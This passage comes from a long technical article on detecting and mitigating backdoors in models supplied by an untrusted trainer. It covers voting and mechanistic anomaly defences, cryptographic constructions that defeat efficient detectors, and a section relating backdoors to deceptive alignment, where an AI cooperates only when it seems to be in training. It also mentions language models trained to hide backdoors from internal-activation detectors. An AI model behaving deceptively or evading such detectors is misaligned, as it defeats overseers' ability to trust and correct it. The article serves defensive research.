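A bank with 100 inputs probably wouldn't gain anything either. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of inputs are bad, it needs about 300 trusted examples, none of them bad. A linear function of 100 inputs has only 101 coefficients, so those examples would normally be enough to fit it directly, without Snoogle. The theorem reduces the number of trusted examples needed only when there are many more than 100 inputs. But with 10,000 inputs, the model would have to be accurate to 0.0000005, only a few times the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic for numbers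 near 1.

All the paper's mitigators need only black-box access, so a client could in principle run them through the trainer's web service. But the theorems assume the model is a fixed function. A service that stores earlier queries could detect that two of them lie on a line with a third point and adjust its answers. A client is safer running the mitigator on a copy of the model that the trainer can no longer change.

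### The influence that remains

Snoogle can still decide where the cleaned score falls within the allowed error of $\delta$. If the bank approves every score above a threshold, Snoogle could decide whether a score near it is approved.

The bank can weaken this influence by rounding at random. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01. The bank adds a random number between 0 and 0.1 to the cleaned score and rounds the result down to a multiple of 0.1. Two scores that differ by at most 0.01 then round to the same value at least 90% of the time, so Snoogle can affect the result in at most about one case in ten. But the final score may be off by up to 0.11.

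Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give an improved linear mitigator that removes any systematic push up or down. It needs trusted examples and assumes that the true labels are a linear function plus small, independent noise that is as likely to be positive as negative. There is still no such assumption about the delivered model. The mitigator works in three stages:

1. For each trusted example $(x,y)$, pick a second point $x'$ on the line through $x^*$ and $x$. Combine the true label $y$ with the model's score at $x'$ to estimate the score at $x^*$. Snoogle's errors enter only through the score at $x'$.
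2. At a different trusted example, compare the model's score with the true label, and scale the difference up in the same way. This gives an independent error with the same distribution as the one in the first stage. Subtract it from the estimate. Because the two errors have the same distribution, the result is as likely to be too high as too low.
3. Split the results into batches, take the median of each batch, and average the medians.

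The last stage takes the median within each batch of results and then averages the medians. A median ignores outliers as long as they are a minority of the batch, and averaging the medians is unbiased because the results are symmetric around the right answer. Statisticians usually average within batches and then take the median, but that fails if, say, a third of the results are outliers. Even with only two results per batch, a majority of batches (five in nine) would contain an outlier, which could shift the batch's average by any amount.

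The average cleaned score for any application then equals the true linear score exactly. Snoogle can no longer sell a way to push the score in one direction, but it can still make the score more erratic, which might appeal to an applicant who would otherwise be refused.

In theory, the improvement also makes the error grow less. For a large enough number of inputs $n$, a model accurate to $\delta/n$ gives cleaned scores accurate to $\delta/n^{1/10}$, using about $\sqrt n \ln n$ trusted examples. But the proof's constants are so loose that its bound on the probability of failure drops below 1 only with more than $10^{17}$ trusted examples. The method may work far better in practice, but at realistic sizes the proof guarantees only that the average is right.

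### Polynomial scores

For scores that follow a polynomial of degree $d$, the mitigator picks $d+1$ points on a line through $x^*$, each uniformly distributed over the region. It fits a polynomial in one variable to the model's answers, reads off its value at $x^*$, and takes the median over $s$ repetitions. This takes $s(d+1)$ queries and no trusted examples. The model may be arbitrarily wrong on up to $1/(20d)$ of inputs, but on the rest it has to be accurate to

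$$\delta_0 = \frac{\delta}{4\,(80nd^2)^d}.$$

With 100 inputs, degree 2 and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. Single-precision numbers can't represent scores near 1 that finely, so the theorem rules out the number formats most neural networks use.

Some growth in error is unavoidable. Take $d = 2$ and inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, and suppose the true score is either 0 everywhere or $1 - \|x\|^2$, where $\|x\|$ is the distance from the centre. Almost all of the ball lies near its surface, so these two rules differ by less than 0.1 on 99.5% of inputs, and a model that always outputs 0 is accurate under both. But at the centre the true score is 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second, and querying the model cannot help determine which rule is true. Any mitigator that uses only the model must therefore be wrong by at least ½ at the centre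 under one of the rules.

The same argument shows that, for any even degree $d$, errors must grow at least in proportion to $n^{d/4}$ when the goal is to recover the true score. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues say that a more elaborate version covers mitigators that also have trusted examples. In the example above, errors must grow by at least a factor of five, whereas the theorem allows a factor of 4 billion. A better method could therefore need much less accuracy, but it could not eliminate the growth in high dimensions.

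### Where mitigation can't beat retraining

Two further results explain why every theorem here assumes a particular kind of data. The first builds on work by Vitaly Feldman from 2009. Suppose that a mitigator worked for every data distribution. It would then also work when the delivered model is perfectly honest and always right, so it would be an algorithm that learns a function by querying it. Feldman showed that such queries hardly help a learner that must cope with every distribution:

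1. Draw a large enough random sample of labelled examples.
2. Treat the sample as if it were the entire population, and run the query-based learner on it. There is no need for a model to answer its queries, because the sample already contains every label that matters.
3. The result does well on the sample, and since the sample is large, it also does well on the real population.

The sample size depends mainly on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the mitigator runs in time $t$, the client can learn from scratch in time $t$ plus the time to draw the sample. So a universal mitigator can't make a task easy if learning it from scratch is hard.

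The argument fails for a mitigator that only has to work on uniformly distributed inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform. Queries can then help enormously. For example, cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can learn a parity function from random examples if some of the labels are wrong, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can learn it quickly with queries.

The second result shows that evenly spread inputs aren't enough if the labels have no structure. Suppose each input's label is chosen by a coin toss. One label then reveals nothing about any other, so a mitigator with $k$ trusted examples and $q$ queries can do no better than memorise the $k+q$ labels it has seen and guess the rest. A learner with about $2(k+q)$ random examples does just as well without the model. This proof covers black-box access, but Christiano and colleagues have a similar result for defenders who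 can read the weights, under cryptographic assumptions.

### Whether real tasks have the right structure

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues published their work in June 2025 at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. The paper contains no experiments, and they describe its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. In his April 2026 lecture, Vafa still listed as open questions how well these methods work in practice and what mathematical structure mitigation needs.

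The theorems fit photographs badly. Picking every pixel uniformly at random produces static, which has no true label, and nobody has measured the model's accuracy on it. Photographs don't form a convex region either, because the point halfway between two photographs is a double exposure. To clean the label of one photograph, the client would need to draw other photographs that are each typical but whose labels together determine the label of the first. No simple rule links the label of a stop sign picture to the labels of random pictures of other things.

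A trusted image generator might help, because it produces each picture from a list of numbers with a known distribution. The client could choose its random points from those lists. But the label would still have to be a simple function of those numbers, and the client would have to trust whoever trained the generator.

Text raises the same problem, and Vafa also lists as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful sense. The tax authority could rewrite a filing in many random ways and take a majority vote on the model's answers. That might remove a trigger that depends on how the filer writes an address. But rewriting has the same weakness as adding noise, because every version would still describe the same filer, and a developer who had put that person on a hidden list could make the model approve all of them.

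Loan scoring fits better, because a bank may have good reason to think that its ideal score is roughly linear. But "roughly linear" is much looser than "linear to within 0.00005", and repayment can't be predicted nearly that precisely. The local theorems also require a numerical score. If a model returns only "approve" or "refuse", its output jumps between two values along a line, so a straight-line estimate from those outputs is meaningless.

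The best candidates are probably models that replace a slow, exact calculation, such as a physical simulation. The true answer contains no noise, the model can be very accurate, and the engineers may know from theory that the answer is close to a low-degree polynomial. The engineers can also choose test inputs that are evenly spread.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest extending the method by looking for other families of data that allow mitigation, and by using the model's weights or architecture, which their mitigators don't use. Vafa asks whether the method could be combined with randomized smoothing, which requires only that the right answer change slowly near the input. That assumption is plausible for many more tasks.

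## Flagging a triggered input at the moment of use

The mitigation theorems apply only when the labels of some inputs determine the labels of others, which excludes most real tasks. The bank could settle for detecting suspicious applications and passing them to a human. In a 2025 ITCS paper, Christiano and colleagues worked out when such detection is possible. Their main theorem holds for every data distribution, but only if the trainer can't choose the trigger.

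### The game

The paper defines detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. All models come from a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start.

1. The attacker picks a data distribution $D$ and an honest model $f$ from the class.
2. A random draw from $D$ produces the trigger $x^*$.
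3. The attacker picks a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class, which must satisfy
$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender should accept the input in the honest case and reject it in the backdoored one. If the attacker can't find a permitted $f^*$, the defender wins the backdoored case automatically. The defender has white-box access and can draw more inputs from $D$, but it gets their labels from the delivered model. The bank would therefore need many old applications but no trusted labels.

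A class is *ε-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. A method that guesses at random wins half the time.

### Why the trigger must be random

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a class of functions that each output 1 on exactly one input. Each function is like a fraud screen that flags only one of the $2^n$ possible tax filings, all of which are equally likely.

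Suppose the developer knew $x^*$ before choosing $f$. It could let $f$ flag only $x^*$ and let $f^*$ flag only some other random filing, so that the two screens disagree on just two filings. In both the honest and backdoored cases, the tax authority would see a screen that flags one random filing, together with an unrelated filing that almost certainly passes. In the backdoored case, that unrelated filing is $x^*$, which passes because the backdoor removed the flag on it. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases have identical distributions, so no detector could do better than chance, however long it ran.

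The actual rules prevent this because the developer has to fix $f$ first. A random $x^*$ is almost never the one filing that $f$ flags, so the only permitted $f^*$ is almost always the screen that flags $x^*$. The tax authority can reject any filing that the screen flags, because an honest screen would flag a random filing with probability only $1/2^n$.

### Voting against the delivered model

Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class. The theorem states that the best confidence any defender can achieve is

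$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. According to the full proof by Christiano and colleagues, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$. No defender can guarantee more than $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, or one half if that is larger.

The winning defence predicts what the honest model would have answered and compares this with what the delivered model does answer:

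1. Draw a batch of about $m$ inputs from $D$ and label them with the delivered model.
2. Use only this batch to predict the label of the input in hand.
3. Repeat with many fresh batches.
4. Reject the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the delivered model's answer.

The second step of the proof uses a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. On a random input, the method errs with probability at most $d/m$. The backdoor can affect its predictions only if the batch contains an input on which $f^*$ and $f$ differ. Larger batches make the predictions more accurate but are also more likely to contain such an input.

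With $d = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and batches of 250,000, each prediction is wrong with probability at most $1{,}000/250{,}000 = 0.004$. If the model was trained honestly, the expected share of wrong votes is at most 0.004, and the chance that more than half are wrong is at most twice that, or 0.008. Out of a million ordinary applications, the bank would send at most about 8,000 to a human by mistake.

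If the model is backdoored, a batch contains an altered input with probability of up to

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{250{,}000} \approx 0.22.$$

Relying on a single prediction would be too risky, but with thousands of batches, the share containing an altered input almost certainly stays below a quarter. The defence then misses the trigger only if at least another quarter of the predictions fail for ordinary reasons, which has probability at most $4 \times 0.004 = 0.016$.

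The published proof estimates the 0.22 more crudely as 0.25, which leaves no margin, so it uses batches of about 200,000. The bounds are then 1% for false alarms and 2% for missed triggers, plus a term that falls below 0.1% with 1,400 batches. The defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

### Where the guarantee runs out

If the backdoor alters one input in a thousand ($\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$), even a batch of 200 contains an altered input about 18% of the time. For a batch that small, the bound on prediction errors is $1{,}000/200 = 5$, which guarantees nothing.

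A cleverer defence wouldn't help. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of application, each with probability 0.001, and the class can label them in every possible way. The attacker picks the honest labels by tossing coins, except for one kind that it always labels 0. If the trigger is any of the other 999 kinds, the attacker flips the trigger's label. The defender sees random labels in both cases and has nothing to compare them with, so it wins at most 50.05% of the time.

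For large networks, the guarantee holds only if the backdoor is triggered very rarely. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an account of the results by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the paper. With a million weights, the bank would get the same 98.5% only if the backdoor affected at most one input in a billion and each batch contained 200 million applications. ARC points out that learning often works much better than VC bounds suggest, and that the voting defence would benefit too.

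There is also a version without voting. The defender draws a random function $h$ from the class, with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

where $f'$ is the delivered model, $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and $P$ is a weighting fixed in advance. It rejects the input if $h$ disagrees with $f'$ there. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes the probability of drawing any particular $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, which is about 1.5 for $m = 200{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. The attacker therefore has little control over the draw, even at the trigger. With a suitable $P$, this method is almost as good as voting, losing only a logarithmic factor in the error bound.

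### Defence with limited computing

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method takes exponential time, so for a practical defence the client can replace it with an efficient learning algorithm, if one exists. A class of functions is *efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable* if some polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn an accurate classifier from random labelled examples, for any data distribution and any function in the class that supplies the labels.

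Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The client trains many copies on samples of the delivered model and combines their votes. The client needs 922 copies for 99% confidence.

This lets the bank use fewer labels but doesn't reduce computation. If the task is easy enough to learn 922 times, a bank with enough trusted labels could train a classifier itself. Defences that work when learning takes too much computation would be more useful.

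Such defences exist, at least for artificial classes. One such class consists of $2^n$ functions whose outputs are all independent coin tosses. Nobody can learn one of these functions efficiently from examples, because its outputs on some inputs give no information about the rest. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and the defender wins by accepting every input.

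The attacker has more functions to choose from if the class also contains every version of these functions with one answer overridden. If each model's description lists its override separately, the defender only has to check whether the input is the one listed. The class is still too hard to learn. These examples rely on huge random tables that no real model could store. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the tables, but they have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

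### Circuits that no efficient detector can defend

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. Circuits of polynomial size can do nearly everything that neural networks can. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, this class of circuits is not efficiently defendable.

A *pseudorandom function* uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. If the function is *puncturable*, the key's owner can make a punctured key that gives the correct output for every input except one the owner chooses. The correct output for that input still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

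The other ingredient is indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

The attacker makes all inputs equally likely and lets $f$ be an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function with a random key. After learning $x^*$, the attacker punctures the key at that input, so the key can no longer be used to compute the function there. The backdoored $f^*$ is an obfuscated program that returns a stored wrong bit at $x^*$ and uses the punctured key on every other input. The two models disagree on only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

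To see why no efficient detector works, imagine a third model that is built like $f^*$ but stores the right answer.

- The third model gives the same answers as $f$, so the scrambling hides which of the two the defender has.
- The third model differs from $f^*$ only in the stored bit. To tell them apart, the defender would have to know the right answer at $x^*$, which looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the damaged key.

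The input doesn't help either, because $x^*$ is as random as any other input. An efficient defender's chance of winning is therefore at most negligibly above 50%. A defender with unlimited time could almost always win by voting. For circuits described by a billion bits, $d$ is at most a billion, so with 128-bit inputs $15d\varepsilon$ is at most about $4\times10^{-29}$.

This theorem rules out an efficient detector that works for every circuit. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, because even the honest model in the proof is a scrambled program with random-looking answers, which would have no practical use. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for *shallow* circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size. That class is also hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

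Kaneko argues that the obstacle doesn't arise if the backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned data, because the attacker then, unlike Snoogle, never chooses the function directly.

### Decision trees

A *decision tree* applies yes-or-no tests to the input, one after another, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. For decision trees, the defender can do much better than voting. The defender follows the input down the delivered tree, counts the different tests on its path, and rejects the input if there are too many.

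Suppose that every combination of answers is equally likely and that trees have at most $s$ leaves. A random input reaches a leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. The defender rejects if

$$2^{-k} \le \frac{\delta}{s},$$

which guarantees a confidence of $1-\delta$ as long as $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$. With 1,000 leaves and $\delta = 0.01$, the cutoff is $10^{-5}$, so the defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more questions. The backdoor may alter at most one input in 10 billion.

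The proof has two parts:

- *False alarms are rare.* Each leaf beyond the cutoff receives at most a share $\delta/s$ of the inputs. There are at most $s$ such leaves, so together they receive at most a share $\delta$.
- *Triggers go deep.* Because $x^*$ is random, it reaches a shallow leaf in the honest tree with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example, that takes at most 16 questions. Now consider all inputs that give the same answers as $x^*$ to every question on its path in either tree. The two trees disagree on all of them, so their share can't exceed $\varepsilon$. If the paths ask $k$ and $k^*$ questions, that share is at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$. With $k \le 16$ and $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-10}$, $k^*$ has to be at least 18, and the defender rejects.

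In other words, a tree needs a long series of questions to single out a very small group of inputs.

This check takes about as long as using the tree once and needs no other inputs, so the bank could run it on every application. By contrast, any learning algorithm has to look at many examples, and nobody knows whether such trees can be learned efficiently from random examples. The result also shows that detecting a trigger can be easier than learning the task, which matters for a client that had to buy its model.

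The defence assumes that all inputs are equally likely, or at least that the answers are independent of each other, and neither is true of real loan applications. It also relies on the simple structure of trees.

### Looking at how the model reached its answer

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it examines how the model computed its answer instead of comparing that answer with a prediction. For a Boolean formula, the obvious mechanistic defence would flag an input if some gate receives a combination of signals it almost never receives on random inputs.

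Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. Suppose that the honest rule approves an application if answers 3 and 4 are both favourable, or $x_4x_3$, where writing two terms together means "and". The backdoored formula, with $\vee$ for "or", is

$$\big((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

The nested formula simplifies to $x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_4x_3$, which differs from the honest rule only when the first three answers are favourable and the fourth is not. The same pattern works for any number $n$ of answers. In the simplified form, one part of the formula switches on for only one input in $2^{n-1}$, which would reveal the backdoor. In the nested form, every gate receives every combination of signals for at least one input in eight. A mechanistic defence might therefore have to rewrite the formula before checking it.

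Researchers have tried this idea on neural networks, without guarantees, under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Unlike ordinary backdoor detection, it does not assume that rare words or patterns cause the abnormal behaviour, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) explains.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that needs the weights and a small set of trusted examples. The client makes many slightly altered copies of the weights and records each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's own answer to the new input as correct. If the new input relies on the same internal processes as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs from copy to copy, so a weak correlation is a reason to flag it. The argument is that a backdoor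 can't disturb ordinary answers without being noticed, so it has to rely on directions in the weights that ordinary answers hardly depend on.

On image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor, the method had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defense. On language models, it ranked triggered inputs as more suspicious than clean ones at least 98% of the time, including on models trained to hide their backdoors from detectors that inspect internal activations.

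The argument can fail for the Fourier backdoor, whose trigger reverses the sign of every feature and also flips the answer. If the client varies only the output weights, the loss on the triggered application therefore changes almost exactly as it would on the original, and the correlation is just as strong. Varying the hidden weights too would break this symmetry, but nobody has published a test of the method on this backdoor.

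### A trainer who picks the target

The voting proof requires a random trigger, but Snoogle has no reason to choose its triggers at random. The predictions used in voting are accurate only on average over $D$, so they can be wrong on particular inputs, and a trainer may be able to work out which ones.

A mild preference weakens the bound by a limited amount. Suppose the trigger is a random draw from a group that makes up a share $q$ of all applications. The predictions' error within that group can be at most $1/q$ times their overall error, so the 2% bound on missed triggers becomes $2\%/q$. If Snoogle sells only to applicants whom the honest model would refuse, and they make up 20% of the total, the bound rises to 10%. For a group of 2% or less, the bound is at least 100% and so guarantees nothing.

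A trainer who picks a single target can evade the vote. Suppose an honest fraud screen includes a correct rule against a scheme that occurs in one filing in a million, and the developer deletes that rule for a client who uses the scheme. The tax authority trains its copies on batches of 200,000 filings, and they never learn the rule because the delivered model no longer applies it. They pass the client's filing, as the delivered model does, so the vote raises no alarm. As with the single-filing screens, a defender who sees only the altered model can't know which exceptions an honest model would have made.

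The signature backdoor falls outside the theorem for another reason. Its triggers are altered applications that almost never occur in $D$, so accuracy on random applications doesn't guarantee accuracy on them. Copies trained on ordinary applications would probably be unaffected by the altered digits and outvote the delivered model, but that is a guess about how the copies generalise. The mitigation methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover inputs that the attacker chooses, but only for highly structured data.

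Extra computation at the moment of use can also help against inputs chosen by an attacker when the trainer is honest. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task with many valid answers for each input. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, defenders who keep computing after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model they could train within their budget. The paper doesn't consider a trainer who works for the attacker.

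### The connection to deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. The honest model corresponds to a system that always cooperates, and the trigger corresponds to a situation in which the deceptive system doesn't. The training process itself takes the attacker's place, since no person inserts the backdoor.

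ARC doubts that voting would work in practice for this problem, even though the VC theorem seems encouraging. Under the theorem, if the two systems disagreed often enough to defeat the voting defence, they would also disagree often during training, which would presumably correct the bad behaviour. But the situations that set off the bad behaviour would depend on the system's own reasoning instead of a random draw, and copies trained in the same way might become deceptive too. Mechanistic defences seem more promising to ARC because they don't involve training a new model.

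The circuit theorem may also have a counterpart for ordinary trained networks, which are unlikely to be cryptographically obfuscated but are already hard for people to interpret. But developers can observe the whole training process. In the circuit attack, a defender with the original key could compute the right answer at $x^*$ and spot the trigger immediately, and training records might help similarly. ARC therefore proposes studying games in which the defender sees the attacker's computation. It also suggests limiting how much computation the attacker can use, or letting the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

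## Whether detection and mitigation can be separated for classifiers

In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how to clean a classifier's answers without finding out whether it contains a backdoor, even if no efficient test could detect one. In 2025, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that for classification, a defence that detects attacks exists exactly when a defence that mitigates them does. These results seem to contradict each other, because the first allows mitigation where efficient detection is impossible.

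The two results do not conflict, because they concern different kinds of detection. The 2024 paper does not use *model* detection, so the bank never learns whether Snoogle's file contains a backdoor. The 2025 theorem is about *input* detection, in which the defender decides whether to trust the model's answer to a particular input. The papers also differ in who trains the model, and Gluch and Goldwasser cite this difference to explain why the results are compatible.

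### A defender who trains the model

In Gluch and Goldwasser's setting, a task consists of a data distribution $D$ and a rule for which answers are valid. In a classification task, each input has exactly one valid answer. In a generative task, such as summarising a document, it can have many. Everybody knows what kind of task it is, but they can learn about $D$ only by drawing labelled samples. The defence is a protocol with three rounds:

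1. The defender trains a model $f$ and sends it to the attacker, keeping some private notes if it likes.
2. The attacker studies $f$ and sends back an input $\hat x$.
3. The defender responds. In *defence by detection*, it outputs only a bit $b$, where $b=1$ marks the input as suspicious. In *defence by mitigation*, it outputs an answer $\hat y$ as well as $b$.

All parties must run in polynomial time. A defence succeeds if it meets three conditions, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the defender tolerates and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure:

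- *Correctness*: with probability at least $1-\delta$, $f$ is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
- *Completeness*: the defender flags an ordinary input with probability at most $\delta$.
- *Soundness*: against every efficient attacker, with probability at least $1-\delta$, either the answer is right or the defender flags the input. The answer in question is $f(\hat x)$ for detection and $\hat y$ for mitigation.

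This protocol has no untrusted trainer like Snoogle. It would fit the bank's situation if the bank had trained its own classifier and then let applicants study it. "Mitigation" also has a looser meaning here, because a defender who flags an attack and returns nonsense still succeeds, whereas the 2024 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues requires a usable answer every time.

### Why a disagreement works as a flag

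A defender with a detector can easily achieve mitigation by returning $f(\hat x)$ together with the detector's flag. Whenever $f(\hat x)$ is wrong, the flag is raised except with probability $\delta$, and a flagged wrong answer counts as success.

To get detection from mitigation, the defender runs the mitigation to obtain $\hat y$ and $b$, and flags the input if $b=1$ or $\hat y \neq f(\hat x)$. If $f(\hat x)$ is wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mitigation either sets $b=1$ or outputs the correct label. Each input has only one correct label, so a correct $\hat y$ differs from $f(\hat x)$, and the defender flags the input in either case.

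This detector raises a few more false alarms than the mitigation did. It can flag an ordinary input for three reasons:

- The mitigation flags it, with probability at most $\delta$.
- The mitigation gives a wrong answer without flagging it, also with probability at most $\delta$. Soundness covers this case because an attacker is free to send an ordinary input.
- The model $f$ is wrong, with probability at most $\varepsilon+\delta$.

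The total is at most $\varepsilon+3\delta$, or 4% if both tolerances are 1%. The extra computation is one run of $f$ and one comparison.

The protocol also lets the attacker send a batch of inputs, in which case the defender counts how often $f$ and the mitigation disagree. If each is wrong on at most 5% of an ordinary batch, they disagree on at most 10% of it. If an attacker finds a batch on which $f$ is wrong more than 15% of the time and the mitigation at most 5%, $f$ and the mitigation disagree on more than 10%. The defender can therefore flag every batch with more than 10% disagreement.

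### Tasks with many right answers

Two good models will almost always summarise the same document differently, so a defender who flagged every disagreement would flag nearly everything. The defender would have to know whether the model's answer is valid, and comparing it with another valid answer isn't enough to determine that.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for some generative tasks, no other method of detection works either. They construct an artificial task in which every input has a level $k$, and a valid answer is itself an input of level at least $k+\lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$. Writing an input of level $k$ requires a proof that the writer holds $k$ different digital signatures. Labelled samples supply these signatures one at a time, and the proofs are zk-SNARKs, so they don't reveal the signatures. An ordinary input has level $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, so nearly all ordinary inputs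 are easy.

Half of the inputs are ciphertexts under *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A defender can therefore compute answers to these inputs but can't see their level.

As a rough example, ignoring constant factors, suppose the defender collects 10,000 signatures during training. Its model can produce answers up to level 10,000. The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model its own answers in encrypted form, decrypting and checking each one. Every answer raises the level by at least $\sqrt k$, so within about 200 calls the model runs out of signatures and gives an invalid answer. The attacker then sends the defender an encrypted copy of the input that caused the failure.

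A detector can't recognise the attack, because the ciphertext looks like any other encrypted input. The defender can still mitigate it by drawing enough fresh samples to obtain about 200 more signatures and computing, under encryption, an answer at level 10,100. That level is high enough because the attacker has too few signatures to exceed the highest level the model could prove. The defender therefore answers correctly without learning whether it was under attack.

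In general, training uses $K$ samples and mitigation needs only about $\sqrt K$ additional samples. Detection fails even if the detector can draw any polynomial number of samples and the attacker can draw only a constant number. The theorem assumes that strongly unforgeable signatures, publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs and an identity-based form of homomorphic encryption exist. In the July 2025 version, Gluch and Goldwasser added a second task in which the limited resource is running time instead of samples. For this task, they replace the assumptions about signatures and zk-SNARKs with two others, one of which is that certain long computations can't be sped up by doing their steps in parallel.

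These separations need many valid answers, so they don't apply to classifiers.

### An attack or a defence for every learnable task

In October 2026, Gluch and Goldwasser revised the paper with a third author, Struss, and renamed it *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* The revision contains a new theorem about classification. It measures each party's resources by the size of the circuit it can run. For a given size $S$, suppose that a circuit of size about $\sqrt S$ can learn the task. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the following exists:

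- A *transferable attack* of size about $S$. Its inputs fool every defender of size about $\sqrt S$, and no such defender can tell them from ordinary inputs.
- An *adversarial defence* of size about $S$, plus the cost of running the trained model, that holds against every attacker of size about $\sqrt S$.

A task built from public-key encryption has a transferable attack. Each ordinary input contains a plain bit next to an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A learner can read the plain bit and always be right on these inputs. The attacker instead puts a random bit next to the encryption of an unrelated one. A defender that can't break the encryption can't label this input better than chance or notice when the two bits differ.

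One task with a defence is labelling whole numbers 1 if they are at or above an unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. The defender collects labelled examples and flags every number between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Outside this gap, the examples determine the label, so all of the model's mistakes lie inside it. With enough examples for 1% error and a 1% chance of failure, the defender flags at most 3% of ordinary numbers. The defence works even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

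The proof for arbitrary tasks treats the contest as a game, represented by a table with a row for every small attacker and a column for every small defender. Each entry combines the chance that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly with the defender's success in telling that input from an ordinary one. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that each side can play almost optimally by choosing at random from a short list of strategies. The list here has about $\sqrt S$ circuits of size about $\sqrt S$ each, so a circuit containing all of them has size about $S$, which accounts for the quadratic gap.

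If the attackers do well in this game, their list is the transferable attack, and if the defenders do well, their list becomes part of a defence. In that defence, the defender tosses a private coin to choose between two checks. The first flags the input if the list would flag it, and the second flags the input if the list's label differs from the trained model's. The second check again depends on each input having only one right label.

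The guarantees are weak. With an error parameter of 1%, the defence guarantees that, for each small attacker, either the model is wrong on fewer than 25% of the attacker's inputs or the defender flags those inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones. The rates may differ by as little as 1 in 20,000, and the defender may flag the attacker's inputs less often than ordinary ones, so this would not help a bank decide about a single application.

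More importantly for the bank, the defender in this theorem trains the model, starting with an honest learning algorithm and honest samples, while the attacker only sends inputs. A bank that could do this wouldn't need Snoogle to train its model. So even when a task has no transferable attack, the theorem doesn't guarantee a defence for a client who receives a model someone else trained.

### What carries over to an untrusted trainer

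Part of the equivalence still holds when the trainer is malicious. Christiano and colleagues remark that, in their game, detecting a trigger is equivalent to predicting the label that the clean model would have given. The voting defence uses one direction of this equivalence, flagging triggers based on predicted labels. In the other direction, a defender that can detect triggers can predict the clean model's label by keeping the delivered model's answer when there is no flag and reversing it when there is one. This second direction works only if the task has two labels. With more labels, knowing that "speed limit" is wrong for a street sign doesn't tell the defender which other label is right.

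In this game the attacker writes the backdoored model, so the equivalence doesn't rely on an honest trainer. It does rely on a particular honest model for comparison, and the game's trigger is random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input, and they ask for a *canonical* answer that Snoogle had no part in choosing. Christiano and colleagues note this difference but don't work out what a canonical answer implies for detection. It implies a weaker link between detection and mitigation, which can be derived in a few lines.

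Let $\tilde f$ be the delivered model, $g$ the mitigated classifier and $y$ the right label. The bank flags an application $x$ whenever $\tilde f(x)\neq g(x)$. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so on ordinary applications

$$\Pr[\tilde f(x)\neq g(x)] \le \Pr[\tilde f(x)\neq y] + \Pr[g(x)\neq y].$$

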